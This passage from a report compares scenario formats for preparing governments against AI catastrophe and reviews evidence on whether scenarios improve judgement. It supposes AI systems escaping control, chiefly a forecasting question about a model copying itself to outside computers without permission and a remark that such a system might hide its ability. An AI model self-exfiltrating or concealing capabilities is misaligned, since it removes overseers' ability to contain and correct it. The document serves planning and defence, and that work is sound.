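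In the part of the tree that concerns goals, Barrett and Baum list four types of safety measure that developers could build in before the AI starts to improve itself, such as making its goals stable or keeping it open to correction. They did not know whether one successful measure would be enough or whether all four had to work, so they marked that point in the diagram "AND/OR?". If each measure has an independent 30% chance of failing, the chance that safety fails is 0.8% (0.3⁴) when any one measure is enough and 76% (1 − 0.7⁴) when all four are necessary. More precise estimates for each measure would do little to narrow this gap, because it comes from not knowing how the measures work together.

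Critics can show that the tree is incomplete by finding a route to catastrophe that avoids one of its conditions. This is easy if the question covers every AI catastrophe, since a terrorist could use an ordinary AI model to start an epidemic. Barrett and Baum did not claim to cover such cases. Within its scope, the tree has aged fairly well. It includes a "self-improvement specialist", an AI that is worse than humans at most things but talented at programming and AI research. OpenBrain's models fit this description quite well early in *AI 2027*, so an analyst could update the tree without changing its structure.

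### Climate storylines

Climate scientists use a related method, the **storyline**, for outcomes that look unlikely but would do great damage. A storyline traces how such an outcome could happen, one physical step at a time, without first assigning it a probability. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC gave a likely range of about 0.6 to 1 metre for sea-level rise by 2100 under very high emissions. It added that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out, because scientists don't understand well enough how quickly the ice sheets might collapse. A storyline explains what the ice sheets would have to do to cause a rise that large. Coastal planners can then consider a 2-metre rise even though its probability is unknown.

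For AI, a writer could start with an epidemic that kills a million people by 2030 and work out the steps that led to it: someone obtains a capable model, gets past its safeguards, makes the pathogen, and spreads it before doctors notice. The result would closely resemble one tier of a tiered set, with a severity level, assumptions and a date but no probability.

Climate scientists can reject a storyline if it breaks the laws of physics, and measurements of ice sheets can make one more or less credible. Some steps in an AI storyline allow similar tests, such as whether a novice with an AI model can complete a laboratory task. Other steps depend on what criminals or governments choose to do, which the laws of physics can't rule out. A storyline needs revising only when the evidence for one of its steps changes, but this will probably happen more often for AI storylines because AI models change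 much faster than ice sheets.

### Testing the response

In a **stress test**, a bank regulator describes a severe shock and calculates each bank's losses to find out whether the bank could survive it. The regulator doesn't need to know what will cause the next crisis. The US Federal Reserve's 2025 scenario had unemployment rising to 10% and house prices falling by 33%. Banks had to have enough capital left after their losses to meet a minimum requirement. The scenario specified the shock's severity and timing, but not its probability. Supporters value the method because every bank faces the same shock, so the results are comparable.

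A health ministry could do the same for AI by asking every hospital how many patients it could treat if its computers failed for a day, a week or a month. The answers would be useful whether the cause was an AI agent, a criminal or a flood. The ministry could also run the test in reverse, starting with a hospital that can no longer treat emergencies and asking what would have to fail first and whether AI could cause that failure.

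A stress test covers only the shock that the regulator chose. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds. The Federal Reserve's main scenario for 2022 had assumed falling rates, so the test would probably have missed the problem even if the bank had been large enough to be tested. Regulators therefore need new scenarios regularly, and every bank has to supply new data for them.

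**Tabletop exercises** test decisions instead of finances. Players take roles such as a minister, an AI company's chief executive and a hospital director. A facilitator announces events, the players say how they would respond, and the facilitator decides what happens next. For the 2030 question, the exercise might begin with a report that an AI system is running on stolen computers and end with the players arguing over who is allowed to disconnect a data centre.

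Writers can learn from tabletop exercises which of their assumptions about people are weak. If a scenario assumes that a company will warn the government within an hour, and the person playing the chief executive calls the lawyers first, the writers should reconsider that assumption. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises for *AI 2027*, and they count hundreds of participants. They compare their project to the American military's games about a war over Taiwan, which they consider valuable even though nobody can predict such a war.

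The organisers choose the severity and the dates, and the exercise doesn't estimate probabilities. If AI escapes control in 10 of 25 games, that doesn't mean the real chance is 40%, because the organisers decided how each game began and which moves would work. Exercises are also time-consuming to repeat, since a one-day event for 30 people takes 30 working days, plus preparation.

### The formats side by side

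| Format | Severity and assumptions | Dates and odds | How it could be wrong | Work to keep it current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered set | Harm cut-offs; written assumptions for each tier | A time frame for each tier; odds optional | An assumption proves false, or a serious harm fits no scenario | Moderate: revise assumptions and time frames |
| Dated story (*AI 2027*) | Extinction in one ending; many assumptions inside the story | Exact dates; odds only in separate forecasts | Events differ from the story | Low to grade; high to rewrite |
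| Unranked worlds (Government Office for Science) | No harm cut-offs; scores on six uncertainties | One target year; no odds | Hard to show; the set may omit an important world | High: the 2026 edition rewrote every world |
| Forecasting question | One threshold; forecasters' assumptions often hidden | A closing date and a probability | Scores, though slowly for rare events | Low, if the wording survives |
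| Fault tree (Barrett and Baum) | Severity undefined; six explicit conditions | No dates; odds possible | Someone finds a missing route | Low for the structure; higher for any numbers |
| Climate storyline | One severe outcome; each step explained | Usually a date; no odds at first | A step proves impossible | Moderate: follow the evidence for each step |
| Bank stress test | A fixed shock; losses calculated | A timetable; no odds | Losses in a real crisis differ from the calculation | High: new scenario and data each time |
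| Tabletop exercise | Organisers set the harm; players' choices test assumptions | A game clock; no odds | People act differently in a real emergency | High: people must meet again |

Of these formats, only tiered scenarios require writers to describe harm at several levels on one scale, which helps in dividing responsibilities between a hospital, a ministry and an international body. A dated story is better at showing how one event leads to another. Tiered scenarios don't show who judges risks well; a planner needs scored questions for that.

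### Combining formats

A planner can combine formats, using the contrasting worlds as background for a tiered set. An attack on hospital networks might stay in the lowest tier in Slow Burn, where defenders generally keep pace with attackers, but a similar attack could reach a higher tier in Open Frontier, where attackers have the advantage. The UK's health department has adapted three of the five worlds to test its own plans. It left out Slow Burn and Open Frontier because it assumed AI would be advanced.

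A fault tree can show which of a scenario's assumptions must hold together and which are alternatives. A tabletop exercise can test the assumptions about human decisions, and a stress test can show whether services would cope with the harm in each tier. The Government Office for Science suggests a less demanding exercise for low-probability events, in which officials ask what would happen if a policy failed, a trend stopped, or something unexpected occurred. Its three examples are fairly mild, such as countries unexpectedly agreeing on safety standards. A set of tiered scenarios could supply more serious shocks.

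Forecasting questions are most useful when planners attach them to a tier's assumptions. The AI Futures Project did something similar for its story in January 2026, when it invited people to predict that year's test scores, company revenues, public opinion and the amount by which AI speeds up research. These questions close within a year, so forecasters learn how accurate they were long before 2030.

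The loss-of-control scenario at the start assumed that AI systems can keep running on computers their developers do not control. The matching question might be:

> Before 1 January 2028, will an AI developer or a government confirm that an AI system copied itself to an outside computer without permission and ran there for at least 24 hours?

Suppose forecasters give this a 20% chance, to use invented numbers. The planner thinks the full disaster has a 0.1% chance by 2030 and could not happen without such an event first. The chance of disaster given the event is then 0.1% ÷ 20%, or 0.5%. If a government confirms the event, the planner should raise the estimate from 0.1% to 0.5%, and higher if the event happens early, because that leaves more time for the rest of the scenario. If forecasters instead lower their estimate to 5% and nothing else changes, the chance of disaster falls to 0.025%.

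The planner should not treat a "no" as proof that AI systems lack the ability, because a system could have it without using it, or a company could hide an escape. A second question could be whether independent testers will report that a model can copy itself and stay running in a realistic test. If they do while the first question is still open, the planner knows that the assumption about ability holds and can improve security before any system escapes.

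## Do scenario exercises improve judgement and preparation?

Scenario writers hope that readers will consider more possibilities and prepare for more of them. Psychologists have tested how scenarios affect judgement since the 1970s, and found that they can correct some mistakes and cause others. The effect on preparation is harder to test, but Britain's pandemic plans provide some evidence.

### A detailed story can seem likelier than one of its parts

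In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second outcome must be less likely, because it requires the invasion in addition to the suspension. But the average estimate was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, and 0.14% for the suspension.

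Psychologists call this mistake the **conjunction fallacy**. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the breakdown in relations, which made the breakdown easier to believe. In a similar test, 245 Canadian students gave an average probability of 2.2% to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people. When the question specified that an earthquake in California caused the flood, the average rose to 3.1%.

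Each person saw only one version of a question, so nobody could notice the contradiction. Readers of AI scenarios usually see only one version too. A minister who reads a scenario in which criminals steal a model, bribe an engineer and shut down every hospital may give it a higher probability than a colleague gives to a national hospital outage from any cause. The added steps make the story more convincing, but they also make it less probable because every one of them has to happen.

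The wording of the question can reduce the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. With this wording, 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second question. When asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, 25% made the error. When the students also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55, only 11% did.

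A planner could ask assessors to imagine 1,000 decades like the next one and estimate how many would include a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals across the country, and in how many of those the attackers would have used a stolen AI model. This may work less well than it did for heart attacks, because 100 men are easier to picture than 1,000 versions of the 2030s.

### Splitting an event into cases

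Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a broader explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. For example, "death from an accident" covers the same deaths as death from "a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident", yet people generally give the longer description a higher probability. Tversky and Koehler call this kind of added detail **unpacking**. They also found that unpacking the alternatives to an event makes the event seem less likely.

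When there are only two possibilities, people's estimates for them tend to add up to 100%, but with three or more, separate estimates tend to add up to more than 100%, because people give each possibility some extra weight when they consider it by itself.

Asking about each cause of a catastrophe separately can raise the total probability that assessors give to a tier. Suppose they give a 2% chance that AI will kill at least a million people within ten years. If they are instead asked separately about an AI-assisted epidemic, a war that starts with an AI error, a loss of control, and any other cause, their four answers might add up to 6%. The difference doesn't show whether they forgot some of the dangers when they answered 2% or exaggerated the risk when they saw the list.

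A typical set of scenarios describes the disasters at length and groups everything else under "no catastrophe", which can bias assessors' probability estimates. Planners can make the comparison fairer by also describing separate safe futures, such as those in which AI progress stalls, attackers try and fail, developers catch the dangerous model in testing, or governments restrict it in time. The assessors would then divide 100% among all the outcomes, good and bad.

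### Tetlock's political experts

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who scored experts' political forecasts for two decades, found a similar effect when he gave them scenario exercises. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) contrasts "hedgehogs", who interpret events through one big theory, with "foxes", who draw on many ideas and were generally better forecasters.

Consultants promote scenario exercises as a way to make people more open-minded, so Tetlock had experts consider several alternative futures before they gave their probabilities. The experts did become more open-minded, but their forecasts got worse. According to Econlib (2006), they raised their probabilities for events that then did not happen, and the foxes (experts who draw on many ideas rather than one big theory) did this most when they judged their own specialty. Many of them ended up with probabilities that added up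 to more than 100%.

Foxes' judgement probably suffered more because they easily see how a story could come true, whereas hedgehogs can dismiss a future that contradicts their big theory. This is a problem for AI planning because an organiser would naturally choose open-minded specialists for a scenario team.

Making the probabilities add up to 100% only partly solves the problem. Suppose an expert gives a country a 70% chance of staying united, 20% of splitting peacefully and 10% of civil war. After a scenario exercise, the expert's estimates are 65%, 45% and 25%, which add up to 135%. Scaling them down in proportion gives 48%, 33% and 19%. The chance of civil war is still almost double the original estimate, even though the expert has no new evidence and has only imagined it in detail.

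### Causes that nobody listed

An older experiment suggests the opposite, because it shows how easily people overlook a cause missing from a list. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, such as a flat battery or a fault in the fuel system. The last branch covered "all other problems", and people attributed about 8% of failures to it.

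The researchers then gave other people a diagram without three of the main branches. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so the estimate for that category should have risen to about 47%, but it rose to only 14%. Car mechanics made the same kind of mistake, although they must have known about the missing causes.

Readers of a tiered set are likely to do the same. If the set contains a cyberattack, an epidemic and a loss of control over AI, they may treat these as nearly the whole danger. Adding a fourth scenario, such as a small group using AI to seize power, would help them notice a danger they had neglected.

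In both the fault-tree study and support theory, people give a cause more weight when someone names it. The extra weight made estimates of the missing car faults more accurate but made those of Tetlock's experts less accurate.

### Do scenarios make people less sure of themselves?

Overconfidence is another mistake that scenarios might correct. A manager who is 90% sure that next year's sales will fall within a certain range should be right nine times out of ten, but most people's ranges are too narrow for that. For *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker (1993) asked MBA students to forecast quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share, with a range around each forecast. Their ranges became wider after they worked with scenarios.

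Wider ranges are not necessarily better, since a range from zero to infinity would always contain the right answer but be useless. The experiment also had no control group of students who gave a second set of ranges without scenarios, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the question twice.

A later study by Kuhn and Sniezek, which had a control group, found the opposite. Psychology undergraduates forecast social trends 50 years ahead, including world population and the murder rate in Chicago. Those who read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none. The MBA students may have reacted differently because they knew more about their subject, or because their study lacked a control group, but nobody has established which.

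Neither result appeared in a study of experts with real decisions to consider. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes three workshops for American transport agencies that had to choose investments in highways, railways and ports for the next 30 years. The participants included chief executives, logistics managers and government planners. Before the workshop, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment, and how sure they were. They then studied one scenario in a small group, voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it, and heard the results for all the scenarios.

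At one workshop, experts changed their advice or their confidence in 198 of 285 judgements. But their average confidence stayed almost exactly the same, at 81%, because the rises and falls cancelled out. The experts tended to become more favourable towards investments that had done well in their own scenario and less favourable towards those that had done badly. Those who had been completely certain at the start changed their minds about half as often as the others, on average.

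This evidence is weaker than it looks. The same experts who voted an investment useful then shifted their opinions in its favour, so part of the result shows only that people were consistent within a day. Phadnis and colleagues report a probability below 1 in 1,000 that chance alone would produce differences this large, but their published counts give a probability nearer 1 in 100. There was no control group here either, because the agencies wanted advice from every expert.

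### Effects on decisions

Planners may care more about people's decisions than their confidence. In the third of these workshops, at a federal agency, 27 experts chose between funding specific projects and more flexible arrangements, such as setting money aside for ports in general. They favoured the least flexible option in 65% of their answers before the workshop and 50% afterwards. This is a large shift for one day, but each expert gave 13 of the 351 pairs of answers, so the effective sample is much smaller than 351.

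In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, found that scenario planning reduced the framing bias, which makes people choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, more people accept an operation when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die. Scenario planning also improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did, but Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated that quality themselves.

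Scenarios may also make people pay more attention to bad outcomes. Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery. Some used a computer tool that presented the uncertainty as scenarios, while others saw it as a forecast. The scenario group more often chose strategies that worked across the whole range of futures, apparently because they looked harder at the worst ones. This is close to what someone planning against catastrophe wants, but it isn't proof of better judgement, because guarding against every bad future can cost more than the protection is worth.

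Another experiment used a business game in which a successful strategy stopped working. According to *Overcoming strategic persistence*, players who imagined different futures were better at switching strategies, because they came to believe in a new one. How much this helped depended on how well they had been doing before.

### Forecasts that someone scored

Most of these experiments measure confidence or choices, not whether beliefs became more accurate. Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues (2014) could measure accuracy in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* because their participants predicted real events. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes.

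The table shows average Brier scores for forecasts made in the first and last weeks of a question. These scores run from 0 to 2, twice the range of the version described earlier. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answered 50% to yes-or-no questions would score 0.5.

| Training | Alone, first week | Alone, last week | In a team, first week | In a team, last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
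| None | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Scenarios | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Overall, scenario training improved accuracy, and probability training improved it more. The benefit of scenario training was usually small, and team members with that training did slightly worse in the final week than those with no training. Working in a team generally made more difference than either kind of training.

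The course warned people about the dangers of scenarios, which may be why it succeeded where Tetlock's earlier exercises failed. Forecasters learned to imagine new futures, but also to avoid predicting too much change, writing incoherent stories, or giving the possible outcomes a total probability above 100%. The experiment can't show which of these lessons helped. Its questions were also very different from questions about catastrophes. A typical one asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012, and questions stayed open for an average of 102 days.

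### How scenarios can both help and mislead

Schoemaker concluded that scenarios seem to work by countering one bias with another. People are too sure of the future they expect, and a vivid story makes a different future seem more likely than it should. The two errors cancel out if they are about the same size. But when someone has little overconfidence, the story adds a new error, which would explain why scenarios harmed the judgement of Tetlock's foxes.

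Suppose the best available estimate of the probability of an attack that shuts down a country's hospitals is 6%. One official starts at 2% and another at 6%, and both triple their estimates after reading a scenario about the attack. The first official's estimate is now right, and the second's is three times too high. Nobody knows the correct probability of an AI catastrophe, so nobody can tell which officials a scenario about one has helped.

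Whether scenarios help also depends on the task. Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main tool for estimating probabilities. A scenario about hospitals can reveal that nobody has a paper record of patients' medication, which is just as useful to discover if the scenario is very unlikely.

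Carpenter and colleagues' plan to separate scenario writers from underwriters only partly avoids the problem, because the underwriters still read the whole story before they estimate its probability, as the forecasters in Istanbul did. A better procedure would be to have the underwriters make one estimate from the bare definition of the tier, then read the story and estimate again. If the figure doubles, the planner can ask what new fact in the story justified the change. There may be a good one, such as a shared supplier that the underwriters hadn't known about.

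### Britain's reasonable worst case

Governments use scenarios to decide what to stockpile and whom to train, so their record is better evidence about preparation. The British government keeps a confidential National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a shorter version, the National Risk Register. For each risk, officials write a **reasonable worst-case scenario**, which the 2023 register describes as the worst plausible form of the risk, excluding highly unlikely variations.

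A reasonable worst-case scenario gives hospitals and local councils a definite emergency to plan for, and it stops them from spending everything on far-fetched disasters. But officials deliberately leave out some very unlikely outcomes when they write one, and an AI disaster that kills millions could be among them.

Accounts of the time frame differ, probably because the government has changed it. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) report in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. The 2023 register uses two years only for malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyberattacks. It uses five years for accidents and natural hazards, up from two in the previous assessment. Under these rules, officials would use two years for a deliberate AI-assisted epidemic and five years for AI systems that escaped control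 by accident.

Mengesha and colleagues also report a likelihood threshold, which excludes anything that officials expect less than once in 100,000 years. The threshold may matter less than the time horizon. In the 2022 forecasting tournament described earlier, the AI experts' median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 3%. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 1 in 2,600 per year, far above the threshold. Even a 0.1% chance by 2100 would be slightly above it. But if most of the danger lies in the 2030s or later, an assessment covering only two or five years will miss it, whatever the threshold.

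The government also distinguishes acute risks, which need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which cause harm gradually or make other emergencies worse. It treats AI as chronic. This makes some sense, because AI could make cyberattacks and epidemics more likely, and the register already covers both. But a loss of control could be an emergency in its own right. If it has no entry among the acute risks, no official has to write a worst case for it or work out which department would respond.

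### The wrong pandemic

Pandemic influenza was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The 2017 edition warned that half the population could fall ill and that up to 750,000 people could die. It had a separate entry for new infectious diseases, with a worst case of several thousand people ill and up to 100 deaths.

Covid-19, a new infectious disease, killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. That toll was well within the range the government had planned for, but the plans were for influenza. In terms of tiered scenarios, officials had the right severity level but the wrong assumptions about the disease. Their plans didn't anticipate how easily people without symptoms could infect others, and mostly assumed that nobody could stop the disease from spreading.

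In its first report, published in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the government had relied too heavily on a single scenario, pandemic influenza, and on how likely that scenario was. It also found that officials had planned more for coping with the effects of a disease than for preventing its spread. The Inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range, including combinations of risks and longer-term harm.

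Two earlier reviews reached similar conclusions. In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee argued that the government paid too little attention to unlikely but very harmful events and did not look far enough ahead. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the assessment's methods, advised the government to use several scenarios for a risk and to examine how one risk can trigger or worsen another.

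More scenarios help only if they differ in ways that change the response. The missing scenario is easy to name in hindsight, but officials in 2016 could have chosen from dozens of diseases, and a second scenario about Ebola, for instance, would have helped little with Covid-19. If planners had varied just one assumption, whether people can spread the disease before they feel ill, they would have seen the need for mass testing without having to guess which virus would come.

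Follow-up was a problem as well as the choice of scenario. In February 2016, health officials held Exercise Alice, which rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a different coronavirus from the one that causes COVID-19. It drew attention to quarantine, contact tracing and protective equipment, all of which mattered in 2020. Exercise Cygnus, a much larger rehearsal of an influenza pandemic that October, concluded that the country was not ready for a severe one. The Inquiry found that the government had not done enough about the lessons from its exercises. The exercises improved officials' knowledge of what was wrong, but did not give anyone the money or a deadline to fix it.

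### Twelve terrorist attacks out of fifteen

In the years after the attacks of September 2001, the United States government wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios to help federal, state and local agencies prepare for emergencies. Twelve concerned terrorism, including a nuclear bomb, anthrax and a cyberattack. The other three were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the 15 scenarios to work out which abilities the country needed, such as treating mass casualties or searching collapsed buildings. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the choice of scenarios skewed the list towards terrorism. For example, if planners rank abilities by how many scenarios call for them, gathering intelligence on attackers could count in 12 of the 15, while an ability needed only for natural disasters could count in at most three, even if hurricanes and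 earthquakes happen far more often.

Parts of the list were still useful despite this bias, because hospitals need many of the same beds and drugs after a bomb as after an earthquake. But a set of AI scenarios could repeat the mistake if its writers know most about cyberattacks and write four scenarios about them for every one about an epidemic. Readers could then take the number of scenarios about a hazard as a measure of its importance, when it reflects the writers' expertise.

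To avoid this for AI, Mengesha and colleagues chose three yes-or-no features in advance, such as whether someone intended the harm, and collected a scenario for each of the eight combinations. They did this separately for power concentration, loss of control, biological attacks and cyberattacks. The method makes the writers' choices visible, but someone still has to choose the features. Where several scenarios fitted one combination, they took the most severe. They acknowledge that their collection fits the Take-Off world from the UK's *AI Scenarios 2030* better than the Slow Burn world.

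### How much of this applies to AI?

The psychological results probably apply best to AI scenarios. Professional forecasters committed the conjunction fallacy as well as students, and there is no obvious reason people would avoid it when thinking about AI. They may be more prone to it, because they have no past AI catastrophes to check a persuasive scenario against.

The studies of firms are less relevant here because a company that plans for new competitors can see within a few years whether it planned well, and adjust. One study found that firms that used scenario planning grew faster and made more profit, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that successful firms may simply be more likely to use it. Even the transport experts in their workshops were dealing with roads and ports, whose uses people understand well. The workshops tested a single day's use of scenarios, and nobody measured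 how long the effects lasted.

Pandemics are a closer comparison because they are rare and can kill millions, though they are much better understood than AI catastrophes. Before Covid-19, doctors had studied several influenza pandemics and knew roughly how a respiratory virus spreads, but planners still prepared for the wrong kind of pandemic. The case against relying on a single scenario should therefore be stronger for AI, where there is less history to guide the choice. But some AI disasters would resemble familiar emergencies. Ordinary criminals have already disabled hospital computers, so an exercise about an AI-assisted attack can draw on real experience.

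No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether AI scenarios improve judgement or preparation. The tabletop exercises behind *AI 2027* had no comparison group that prepared in another way. Mengesha and colleagues ran a pilot in which they themselves rated what a government would need to be able to do in each of their scenarios, but they covered only 13 of 65 abilities, with at most two ratings each. Existing institutions looked better able to improvise in a biological or cyber emergency than after a loss of control. This is plausible, but the researchers treat it as provisional. The pilot wasn't designed to show whether people who use the scenarios make better decisions than people who don't.

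Such a test would be affordable. Researchers could randomly give 300 officials a tiered set, a single dated story, or a factual briefing of the same length. The officials would then forecast AI events due within a year, such as test results or reported cyberattacks, and the researchers would score their accuracy. Six months later, all the officials would take part in a surprise exercise about an emergency that none of the documents had described, and judges who didn't know what each official had read would mark the responses. The emergency would have to be unfamiliar because a real one may differ from the one officials rehearsed, as it did when British officials rehearsed for influenza and then had to respond to something else.

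## How do tiers lead to decisions?

A government with a tiered set of scenarios still has to decide what to buy, whom to train and when to act. It can prepare for the scenarios with the highest expected harm, or choose measures that help in many scenarios even if they aren't the best in any one. It also needs a way to tell when a scenario is starting to happen and when one is out of date.

### Two ways to choose a measure

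In this example, which uses invented numbers, a government can afford only one of three measures: a factory that can make new vaccines quickly, a legal power to shut down data centres, or a crisis centre that connects hospitals, ministries and AI companies. The last three columns show the share of deaths that each measure would prevent.

| Scenario | Chance in ten years | Deaths | Vaccine factory | Shutdown power | Crisis centre |
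|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on hospital networks | 10% | 1,000 | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| AI-assisted epidemic | 1% | 500,000 | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| Loss of control | 0.1% | 10 million | 0% | 50% | 25% |

A government that goes by expected harm would choose the shutdown power, which prevents 5,010 expected deaths, compared with 4,025 for the crisis centre and 3,000 for the factory. This choice depends on the chance of loss of control, which nobody can measure. If that chance were 0.02%, the shutdown power would prevent only 1,010 expected deaths, and the government would choose the factory instead.

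**Robust decision making**, which Lempert and colleagues recommended for climate policy, favours a measure that does acceptably well in most possible futures. In this example, that measure is the crisis centre. If the other two probabilities stay the same, it prevents at least half as many expected deaths as the best measure, whatever the chance of loss of control. By contrast, the factory would prevent only 6% as many expected deaths as the shutdown power if the chance of loss of control were 1%.

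If the probabilities in the table are right, a government that chooses the crisis centre for its robustness prevents about a fifth fewer expected deaths than it could have. Where a government has long records, as for river floods, it would do better to use the probabilities. The percentages for each measure are also guesses, so analysts need to vary those too. For example, the crisis centre might prevent almost no deaths in any scenario if ministries ignored its calls.

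### The capability-planning pilot

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues applied this approach to AI by asking what a government would need to be able to do. They argue that this is easier to answer than how likely a disaster is. Officials could work out, for example, who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers today, which agency would be responsible, and whether anyone would have the legal power to switch the computers off.

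The researchers chose a different set of three yes-or-no axes for each of the four classes of threat, then collected a published scenario for each combination of answers.

| Threat class | The three axes |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do only a few people have access to the AI? Is the harm tangible? Has the AI begun to improve itself repeatedly? |
| Power concentration | Does someone intend the outcome? Is the user authorised? Does the AI act without human approval? |
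| Biological threats | Does someone intend the outcome? Is the user authorised? Do only a few people have access? |
| Cyber threats | Does someone intend the outcome? Do only a few people have access? Does the AI act without human approval? |

Eight combinations in each class would make 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another. The severity scale has three levels: national or systemic, global catastrophic, and existential.

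The researchers then listed 65 government capabilities, each a combination of an action and a target, such as containing (the action) an AI system that is already in use (the target). They rated a capability in a scenario with three yes-or-no gates and two scores from 1 to 3:

| Rating | Question |
|---|---|
| Applicable (gate) | Does the scenario create a need for the capability? |
| Deployable (gate) | Could a competent government improvise it in time? |
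| Necessary (gate) | Would the response fail without it? |
| Effectiveness (score) | Does it make no real difference (1) or change the course of the crisis (3)? |
| Externalities (score) | Does it cost only money and effort (1), or do lasting harm or hurt people who faced little of the risk (3)? |

The answers depend on timing, because cutting off an AI system may work on the first day and fail on the tenth. The raters therefore divided each scenario into points in time and judged a capability's effectiveness at the earliest point when it was needed, a government acting in good faith would know to use it, and it could still reach its target.

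### Five rules for choosing capabilities

A government can apply different rules to the same ratings and, for each rule, calculate the share of scenarios in which a capability qualifies.

| Rule | When a capability qualifies |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
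| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | It is load-bearing in an existential scenario |

"No-regret" is a generous name, because a capability can qualify even if its side effects get a middle score, which the researchers call "significant". The paper also defines the worst-case rule in two ways, counting only existential scenarios in the results but including global catastrophes in a footnote.

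Coordination did best under nearly every rule. The two leading families of capabilities were getting a government's own institutions into action and acting jointly with other countries. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if this result holds up, a government could start on coordination before deciding how much risk to accept. As inexpensive first steps, they recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking which working relationships with AI companies and foreign regulators already exist.

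The agreement between rules is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rules overlap. Any capability that qualifies as decisive-only or do-no-harm in a scenario also qualifies as no-regret there. In addition, coordination is so broad that it would help a little in almost every scenario. When only decisive help counted, containing AI systems already in use came first, qualifying in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualified in 4%.

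Containment also stood out in the existential tier. Of the 13 capabilities the researchers rated, nine were already useful in global catastrophes. The other four were required only in existential scenarios, and all were forms of containment, aimed at computing power, models, systems in use and infrastructure. Preparing for existential scenarios might therefore add only these four capabilities to the plan. But the ratings don't quite fit the previous result, that containing systems in use was decisive in 32% of scenarios, or about nine of 28. Only seven scenarios were existential, so at least two others must also need that capability. They may be cyber scenarios, because the researchers had not rated the severity of those.

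Even a capability that was indispensable in all seven existential scenarios would score only 25% under the worst-case rule if there are 28 scenarios in total. A planner who compared that figure with the no-regret column could wrongly conclude that the capability was unimportant.

In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be only 28%. A government that paid for half of the list could therefore get very little benefit. It also couldn't count on improvising the rest, because the gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for power concentration, compared with 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyber threats.

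These results are provisional because the researchers rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, at most twice each. A single rater would have to make 1,820 judgements to cover all 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios. The researchers tried using AI language models as raters, but say someone would first have to check the models against human experts. The method also measures only what governments need, not what any particular government has, and it can't show how to divide a budget.

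### Equal weights are still weights

The pilot gives every scenario the same weight to avoid guessing which is most likely. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that this is not neutral, because the choice of which scenarios to include is then itself a form of weighting.

Suppose a library has eight scenarios in each of the four classes. One capability, such as repairing software quickly, helps only in the eight cyber scenarios, so it scores 8 out of 32, or 25%. Another, such as a public warning system, helps in three scenarios in every class, so it scores 12 out of 32, or 37.5%. If the writers then add eight more cyber scenarios of the same kind, the software capability scores 16 out of 40, or 40%. The warning system helps in three of the new scenarios, so it scores 15 out of 40, which is still 37.5%. The software capability now ranks higher, even though there is no new evidence about the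 risk of cyberattacks.

The axes have the same effect within a class. By design, half of the loss-of-control scenarios involve an AI that has begun repeatedly improving itself, so the ranking treats this as if it were as likely as not. The researchers also preferred severe scenarios, which favours capabilities useful in extreme cases.

A planner can test how much the choice of scenarios matters by recalculating the ranking with different weights, for example by counting each class double in turn. The choice matters less if the same capabilities stay near the top. If the order changes, the planner has to defend the weights openly.

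### Warning levels for loss of control

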